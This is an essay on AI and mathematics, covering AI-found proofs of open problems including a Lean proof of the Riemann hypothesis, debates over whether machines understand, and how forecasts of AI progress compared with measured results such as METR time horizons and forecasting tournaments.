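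### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In March 2025, researchers from the MathArena project gave leading language models the six problems from that year's US math olympiad, shortly after the contest, and had experts grade the proofs. Almost all the models earned less than 5% of the points. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter. So that spring there was good evidence that language models could not write proofs.

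Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limits. These models were not yet public, and the best publicly available model that MathArena tested on the same problems fell short of a bronze medal. DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, which develops a language for writing computer-checkable proofs.

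Olympiad problems have known solutions, and a talented teenager can find them in a few hours. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof.

By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture states that if a map's coordinates are polynomials and its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to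 verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, as Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* recounts.

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, dates from 1859. It gives the location of a certain function's zeros, which controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude.

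A program can confirm that such a proof is valid, but people still have to make sure that it proves the right statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that mathematicians had already stated the hypothesis in Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written programs had accepted the proof. Using several programs guards against a bug in any one of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that earlier that year AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, which led him to write a formally verified checker. His checker was one of the programs that accepted the proof.

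These were only the most famous results. In October OpenAI had also released hundreds of AI-driven solutions to long-standing open questions, according to *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, so no search for a counterexample could have settled it, though the unit distance and Jacobian results might suggest that AI is mainly good at such searches.

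### Whether the proofs refute Penrose

The AI proofs do not refute his strict claim. A Lean proof is a derivation in a formal system, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that the proof of the hypothesis depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem of that system, whereas Gödel's theorem is about truths that a system cannot prove. A machine could prove theorems indefinitely without showing that it can match everything human mathematicians can see in principle.

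The proofs do count against Penrose's practical expectation. In principle, a program could find any Lean proof by listing every possible text in order of length and checking each one. But with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts just 100 characters long, so finding a long proof requires choosing promising ideas. People usually call this mathematical insight, and he thought it needed a conscious mind.

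A defender could point out that a conscious mathematician took part. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach, although also that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. So the Riemann proof alone does not show what Claude could have done without him. Penrose had also written that a computer supplied with a list of correct answers only passes on the understanding of whoever compiled the list. This argument helps a defender less, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to supply. Claude did learn from centuries of human mathematics, as human mathematicians do.

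Penrose does not appear to have commented publicly on the proofs of 2026. According to *Roger Penrose の語る「意識と量子力学」* (2025), a machine-made Japanese summary of an interview posted that November, he still credits Gödel's theorem with convincing him that understanding is not computational, and still holds that AI lacks understanding. In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, the science writer Highfield (2026) argues more mildly that because some well-defined problems are beyond any computer, we should be wary of assuming that digital computation can reproduce whatever a brain does. He doesn't name a task at which computers will fail, so no theorem they prove could count against his argument.

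### What a proof is for

The main objection to the AI proofs is now that they do not give mathematicians what they want from a proof. De Toffoli and Duede report that many mathematicians are deeply unhappy with the results. Some reasons are practical, such as fears for their careers and anger that companies announced solutions without the usual review. Others concern understanding. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) repeats Tao's point that solving problems, building theories and developing understanding have supported one another, so that success at one could be taken as a sign of success at the others. Idrissi thinks AI is starting to break that connection.

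De Toffoli and Duede give the fullest philosophical version of the objection, arguing that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that a mathematician can in principle check it and believe the theorem without trusting anyone. The Riemann proof falls well short of this standard. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language, and that one would be about 60,000 pages long. Almost everyone who believes the theorem is trusting software and the people who ran it.

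De Toffoli and Duede write that for most of history, proving a new theorem required a grasp of the ideas that make it true. A sceptic could once have used this premise to argue that machines would never prove deep theorems. The events of 2026 suggest that the requirement applied only to people and the methods they had. Declining to call the Lean file a proof is a decision about how to use the word. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. One of them guarantees that a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by less than √x ln x / (8π), for x of at least 2,657.

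Mathematicians' formal definition of proof long seemed compatible with what they expected of proofs in practice. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. Mathematicians cited this definition when they boasted that their subject deals in objective truth, but Nesterov knows of none who ever submitted an article written that way. Alpöge's file meets Hilbert's definition much better than an ordinary journal article does, but it lacks the readability mathematicians expect in practice.

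The AI researcher Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, calls the complaint about insight another case of moving the goalposts, which is unfair to many of the people who make it. Idrissi points out that William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding. Idrissi uses language models heavily in his research, but says that if a model settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested but not satisfied until he knew what made the answer true. He also thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable by itself.

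The further claim that AI *cannot* supply understanding is a forecast about capability. Some AI results are already easy to check, including the Jacobian counterexample. Letovsky suggests that, given a shared library of concepts, how comprehensible a proof is depends largely on its length, and that machines could search for shorter versions. On 25 November, five days after the original release, a version of the Riemann proof appeared with 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. That is still far too long to read for pleasure, and even a short proof can be obscure. For now, Idrissi finds the models poor at exposition and has seen little evidence that they can build a theory or decide which results a paper should be organised around. These observations are about current models and may not hold for later ones.

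Other skeptics now focus on whether AI can pose good questions instead of whether it can prove theorems. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematical statistician Häggström (2026) describes a colleague who told him, less than a week after the Riemann proof, that AI has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis because it is incapable of genuine creativity. This could be tested, but not soon, because a question's importance can take a long time to become clear. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis in passing in 1859, and mathematicians took decades to find out how much depended on it.

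## Why the inference is attractive and survives failed predictions

Within a week of the Riemann proof, Häggström's colleague claimed that AI could not do something else because it lacked genuine creativity. After Deep Blue won at chess, people similarly pointed to Go as something AI could not do. The inference is attractive because it works well for people, who until recently were the only examples anyone had.

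### A rule that works for people

A person who can explain a tax rule can usually apply it, and one who can't say what a fraction is will probably fail calculus. Examiners rely on such correlations when they infer from a dozen questions how a student would do on thousands of others. They can learn a lot from a wrong answer to an easy question. If weak students get 7 × 8 wrong 20% of the time and strong students 1%, a wrong answer is 20 times as likely from a weak student. But if strong and weak language models both miscount the letters in a word 10% of the time, a miscount doesn't help distinguish them.

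Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people allow for this. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and it did no worse on the problems people find hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those, although human difficulty affected their predictions only about half as much as when they predicted a person's answers. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

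Dreyfuss and Raux found the same habit among parents who saw useless answers from a parenting chatbot that is usually accurate. In their illustration, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat and advice on baby food would be equally useless, but only the second seems stupid. Of the parents who saw mistakes that seemed stupid, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more reasonable mistakes.

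This helps explain why GPT-3's answer that fried eggs eat toast was such persuasive evidence of its limits, because a person who believed that would have trouble with almost everything else.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants left their estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained BERT to find pairs that would change people's minds. They collected 18,972 examples in total. BERT's predictions suggest that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

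The researchers then compared BERT's estimates of what people would believe with how eight models performed. If someone is 80% sure that a model will answer correctly, they score 0.8 when it does and 0.2 × α when it doesn't, where α sets the weight on the model's mistakes. An α of 1 suits a user who will rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. These are some of the scores, rescaled so that 1 is perfect:

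| Model | User wants 50% confidence | User wants 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the easiest model for the first user to predict and the hardest for the second. The differences in the last column are tiny, but they plausibly arise because a model that gets more questions right raises people's confidence in general, including on the questions it will get wrong. Llama-2, for example, worked out where one player in a football team ended up after several swaps, then failed a nearly identical question about another player.

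So judging models like people leads to overestimates as well as underestimates. In a smaller comparison using chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people predicted other people better than they predicted language models. Experience may not correct this habit quickly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

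*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) calls such inferences "anthropomorphic generalizations". The term fits some sceptics as well as enthusiasts. Someone who concludes from one counting mistake that a chatbot must be useless at law is judging it as they would judge a person who could not count.

### Does denying a mind lower expectations?

These experiments test how people generalise from one answer to another. Hardly any research has directly tested whether people who deny that machines have minds also expect less of them. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) may come closest. Students at a Chinese university rated the logic of two texts on the same topic, one by a chatbot and one by a student, and answered questions about AI writing. Cun and colleagues report that students who thought poorly of AI's logic rated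 the chatbot's text lower relative to the student's.

This is weak evidence. The study used a single pair of texts, and one of its tables, if its labels are correct, shows the opposite result. In addition, the students doubted AI's logical ability, which a person can do without holding any view about machine minds.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separated the two questions better. They asked 410 American adults how far ChatGPT was conscious and how capable it was of 20 mental states. The participants also guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. (It really came from earlier participants.)

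People who believed ChatGPT could know, reason and plan took its advice more often in the task. Those who believed it had emotions took its advice slightly less often. People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take its advice more often.

People who thought ChatGPT felt nothing, then, were no less willing to listen to it, at least on questions about populations. If that is typical, few people reason directly from "it has no experiences" to "it will get this wrong". They more likely reach that conclusion through a word that can refer to either inner experience or functional ability. The obvious candidate is "understanding", which was not among the 20 states.

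### What people value after reading about AI

Researchers have long used the term "AI effect" for the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin used the term for something slightly different. They had noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories often sounded defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do.

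*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes Santoro and Monin's main experiment. They listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and holding beliefs. About 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did.

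Santoro and Monin had also expected readers to downgrade logic and the other shared attributes, but the readers did not. They gave more weight to what machines lack without giving less to what machines can do. A critic who says that chess never required thought is downgrading something machines can do, which these readers did not do. The experiment also measured what people consider essential to being human, not what they think takes intelligence or what they expect AI to do next.

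The effect may have changed since Santoro and Monin studied it. They note in an account for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Pilyoung's *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind* describes a study in which exposure to ChatGPT led people to question whether the human mind is unique, even in its capacity to feel.

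There is better evidence that views about human uniqueness affect how people judge finished work. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, *Defending humankind* found that people judged the same artwork to be less creative when it was labeled as AI-made. The bias was stronger among those who believed that only humans are creative. A fair test of machine creativity therefore has to hide from the judges whether a person or an AI made each work.

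### Seven claims in one phrase

Failed predictions also survive because people state them in phrases with several meanings. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates seven things that people may mean when they call a language model a stochastic parrot:

- It only follows statistics about which words come after which.
- It lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning, such as weighing alternatives.
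- Its skill is a brittle by-product of training and will collapse in unfamiliar conditions.
- It cannot change its beliefs, because its weights are fixed.
- Nobody can hold it to account for what it says, so it isn't really giving reasons.
- It has no goals of its own, and reasoning needs a goal.
- It lacks consciousness, a soul or something else that no computation can supply.

One commenter pointed out that the list leaves out grounding, which was the point of the octopus story.

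On this analysis, the first claim is refuted. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, so a table of observed word sequences would have no entry for most of the longer passages that users type. No performance could count against the last claim. The relevant evidence also differs widely among three of the other claims.

**Brittleness** is the easiest claim to test. A critic can predict how much a model's score and a person's score will each fall when somebody rewords the questions or adds an irrelevant remark. If the model's score falls no more than people's scores do on questions written after its training ended, the claim is wrong about that model and those changes. The evidence so far is mixed, as the kiwi problems and the ring attack on KataGo showed.

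**The wrong kind of internal process** is a testable objection only if the critic says which process is missing. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, for example, argues that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules for operating on them. Researchers could look for such a mechanism inside a network and check whether disabling it spoils the answers, as they did with the Othello board. Or they might find a system that reasons reliably without one, which would show that it isn't needed. But if a critic responds to both results by saying that the reasoning is still not genuine, and cannot say what genuine reasoning would look like inside a machine, no experiment can test the objection.

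The claim that AI systems can't reason because they **lack accountability** has little to do with performance, so no benchmark result would support or undermine it. On this view, giving a reason means taking responsibility for it, and a chatbot that argues flawlessly still takes none. Changes in society could count against the claim, for example if courts let AI systems make binding commitments and imposed penalties for breaking them. So could a counterexample, such as a castaway who works out how to make fire and seems to be reasoning, though nobody is there to hold them to account. A defender could reply that the castaway learned to reason among other people.

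Suppose someone calls language models parrots in 2024 and predicts that they will fail at any new kind of puzzle. By 2026 the models are solving new puzzles, and the speaker says that this isn't real reasoning. When researchers find something inside a model that looks like reasoning, the speaker says that something that can't answer for its words can't reason at all. People can defend each of these positions, and because the speaker calls the models parrots throughout, it doesn't feel as if any claim has been withdrawn. But if the speaker then says that AI won't be able to draft contracts because it is only a parrot, they are making a mistake, because that conclusion doesn't follow from the claim they have retreated to.

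This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The analysis borrows Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for groups that agree on a phrase while meaning different things by it. One person's evidence that models are brittle then seems to support another's point about accountability. People on the other side can make the same mistake when they show that a model can handle new puzzles and think this answers the worry about who is responsible for its mistakes.

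Emily Bender now says that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis. Margaret Mitchell, who coined the phrase with Bender and two others, gave a different account of its purpose in a 2026 blog post, saying it was meant to expose the error of inferring intelligence from fluent language. She writes that when a system's output seems human, people start to assume that thought and understanding produced it, although those concepts "were all developed to describe other kinds of things". She applies the phrase to language models but not to the larger AI systems built around them.

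The LessWrong analysis agrees that this is a real problem, but doubts that the phrase itself conveyed that argument. The 2021 paper does warn, just after introducing the phrase, that people readily find meaning and intent in fluent text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that human-like performance need not come from a human-like mind. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's fluency as proof of intelligence, but it is not a reason to expect the chatbot to fail.

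How much harm humanising language does seems to depend on where people encounter it. Dreyfuss and Raux had people repeatedly choose whether an AI or a human should do a mathematics problem. The AI was better at one set of problems and humans were better at the other. 34% of people ended up giving the AI both sets when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a black box.

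The wording of articles about AI may matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people read either that nobody understands how models "think" or that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made almost no difference to readers' views, including whether AI would match doctors within 10 to 20 years, though there was weak evidence of an effect for teachers when the passages were about language models. A text warning of catastrophe did shift some opinions, so one sitting was long enough to change people's minds. Hou and colleagues did not test the effect of years of exposure.

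### When it is fair to change the test

A critic who proposes a new test after a machine passes the old one is not necessarily evading the result. Niven and Kao showed that BERT could do well on a test of understanding arguments without seeing the arguments, so anyone who hoped to measure comprehension was right to want a better test.

This revision is fair because researchers could have found the fault whether BERT's original score was high or low. The revision would be harder to defend if the only sign of a fault were that a machine had passed.

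A critic can make later disputes easier to settle by saying beforehand what result would count against which claim. For example, a critic might say, "If a model gets 95% of these questions right by June 2028, I will accept that answering them doesn't require understanding." This doesn't commit the critic to saying that the model understands. If the test later proves faulty, the critic can still reject it as a measure of understanding, but should admit to being wrong about whether a machine would pass.

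Some people have revised their views openly, as Hofstadter did about chess in 1996. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, a critic who had used the parrot comparison says he is "stepping back" from it for systems made of several agents. By contrast, a mathematician who once said that no machine would prove a deep theorem, and now says only that an unreadable proof isn't a proof, has not admitted to being wrong.

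Naming a test in advance does not prevent every dispute. Readers argued over Scott Alexander's first claim to have won his bet with Vitor, but they disagreed about details of particular pictures, which people can settle by looking.

Häggström's colleague could similarly ask a panel of mathematicians to rate new open problems, some from AI and some from people, without telling them which were which. He could say in advance what rating would change his mind. The panel could tell him whether experts find the AI's questions worth working on, but not whether any of the problems would one day matter as much as the Riemann hypothesis.

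## How forecasts compared with what happened

Few people who made claims about AI's limits named a test and a date in advance, so it is hard to count how often each side was right. The forecasts that people remember are a poor sample. Piet Hut's hundred years for Go is famous because it was so far off, but hardly anyone quotes the people who said correctly, in 1970 or 1990, that computers would still be bad at conversation ten years later. A list of ten failed forecasts doesn't show whether the reasoning behind them was reliable, because it leaves out how many forecasts were made. Ten failures out of twelve would discredit that reasoning, while ten out of a thousand would be an excellent record.

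Forecasts that machines will "never" do something bias the sample further. Events can prove such a forecast wrong but cannot prove it right, so any list of those that events have settled consists entirely of failures, however good the forecasters were. Conversely, nothing can prove optimists wrong when they say "eventually". We can therefore compare the two sides only on forecasts that give a date.

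### Optimists who gave dates

Herbert Simon published his chess forecast in a 1958 paper with Allen Newell. They also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, computers would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of the four forecasts had come true by 1968. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but in 1985 they still could not do most of that work.

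Simon and Newell had also written that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that the range of problems these machines could handle would soon match the range of the human mind. They inferred that machines could do the work because they had minds, which is the reverse of the sceptics' inference and was no more reliable. Even someone who agreed that the programs of 1958 were thinking could not have told from this how long computers would take to master chess.

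In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors, so even a correct forecast about reading images would not have been enough to predict how many radiologists hospitals need.

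Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. People who doubted that date were right. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in 2025, in part of one city and with an employee in each car. But people who doubted that a car could drive itself through traffic were wrong, because another company, Waymo, had opened a service with no driver to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

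### Extending a trend

Forecasters can measure performance and assume the trend will continue, without deciding whether machines think. The simplest method is to plot the best score on a benchmark over time and extend the line. This stops working as the score nears 100%, because a better system can no longer score much higher.

Scaling laws instead predict a language model's loss, the average penalty in next-token training, from the size of the model and the amount of text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022:

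L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81. OpenAI used a similar law to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

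Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.81 what the model will be able to do. As in the earlier multiplication example, a model can gain an ability while its average loss hardly changes. OpenAI also found a task on which larger models did steadily worse until GPT-4 did very well, so a prediction based on the earlier trend would have been wrong.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to useful work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

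p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person would. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

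METR published its latest figures in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Taking a week as 40 hours, the horizon m months later would be

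40 × 2^(m/3.6) hours.

At that rate, the horizon would reach about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, after twelve months, and 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the summer of 2028. If the doubling time went back to seven months, its long-run average up to 2025, the horizon would reach about 130 hours after a year and 2,000 hours in early 2030.

The starting time horizon matters less than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the forecast date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it could also be wrong if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

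Starting from early 2025, when the longest horizon was about 50 minutes, the same calculation would have given less than 7 hours by November 2026, after three doublings of seven months each. That is about a sixth of what METR found. Someone who relied on the long-run trend would have underestimated progress even without a view on whether AI systems understand anything or are conscious.

### What the horizon leaves out

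METR's chart shows every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step, but some doublings seem to be much easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

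The length of the time horizon also depends on which tasks the testers choose. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to another benchmark and finds a similar pace, a doubling every 4.8 months. But it estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, compared with METR's estimate of about 12.

METR's original tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. They come with clear instructions and a program can score them, which is not true of most jobs. The November update added tasks that need judgement. Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

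Agents' time horizons look shorter inside AI companies. In November OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which includes data on its researchers' use of agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with a week on METR's tasks.

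In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons at 80% reliability that are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. These ratios are rough because he had to convert scores on a different index into METR horizons. Naam also discusses the objection that the companies' figures would be too low if some of the internal tasks were impossible. Still, only a very large error would close the gap. Anyone who used METR's horizon to predict how much of a researcher's week an agent could take over would probably have greatly overestimated it.

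Forecasters who know METR's data well have been wrong in both directions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. That led her to write *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) by March and raise her forecast for December to more than 100 hours. Given the November figure of about 40 hours, her first forecast seems too low and her second too high, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

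In 2025, by contrast, AI progressed more slowly than some forecasts had suggested. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached just over two that month. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, also predicted faster progress than occurred. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that its curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but the best measured figure in April 2026 was still only an hour and a half.

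### Forecasting contests

In a forecasting contest, everyone answers the same questions by the same date, so nobody can select only the failed predictions afterwards. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Professional forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The result was 50.3%, far outside the range they had thought likely (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). They also underestimated progress on a set of multiple-choice exams, predicting 57% when the result was 68%. But they overestimated progress on another of the benchmarks, which tests how robust image classifiers are to pictures altered to fool them.

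The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. If it had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7% and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic, which is a good reason not to judge anyone on a single question.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the new MATH score fell near the middle of his distribution, at the 41st percentile. He had estimated how many points might come from engineering changes such as more mathematical training text or a larger model. He left out some changes that mattered, but he didn't need to decide whether a model understood the problems.

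The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on all kinds of questions. They debated with one another and could revise their answers. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an outcome, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. These are the probabilities that participants had given to what happened in AI:

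| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their underestimates of AI progress. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

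The olympiad result may also exaggerate how wrong the forecasts were. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder. With a less favourable set of problems, similar models might have missed the gold medal.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a simple program that continued the current trend. Even the median of their forecasts did not clearly beat it.

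For 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, most of whom expected very rapid progress. Half thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
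| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately than the earlier groups, perhaps because they expected rapid progress and progress was rapid. They also had to look only a year ahead. But they still expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached.

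The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

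The median expert also gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter doublings, so someone who held both views would expect each doubling after 2026 to take more than two years. Even the slow long-run trend would reach eight hours during 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they were forecasting a break in the trend that nobody has seen yet.

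The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050. The panel defined this as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Panelists were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, so their answers also depend on how each expects the others to judge.

### Views about understanding

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language-processing researchers about their views on the field. The researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", with 51% agreeing that it could. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, although respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. And 73% thought AI automation could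 plausibly change the economy this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

If roughly the same people answered each question, at least 34% thought a text-only model could understand language but did not agree that scaling would be enough, and at least 22% thought an economic upheaval plausible but did not agree that such a model could understand language. Many of these researchers therefore did not base their expectations about capability on their view of understanding, or the other way round.

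The survey did not score forecasts, so it does not show whether people who believe in machine understanding predict AI progress better. Contest organisers have examined some related beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between accuracy in its 2022 tournament and views about the risk of human extinction. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Neither belief is about whether machines understand, and both comparisons cover only a few years.

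The Forecasting Research Institute could easily test this directly. It could ask its panel Michael's question about text-only models and another about consciousness, then compare each panelist's answers with the accuracy of their forecasts as those come due.

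## Whether knowing that a system understands would improve a forecast

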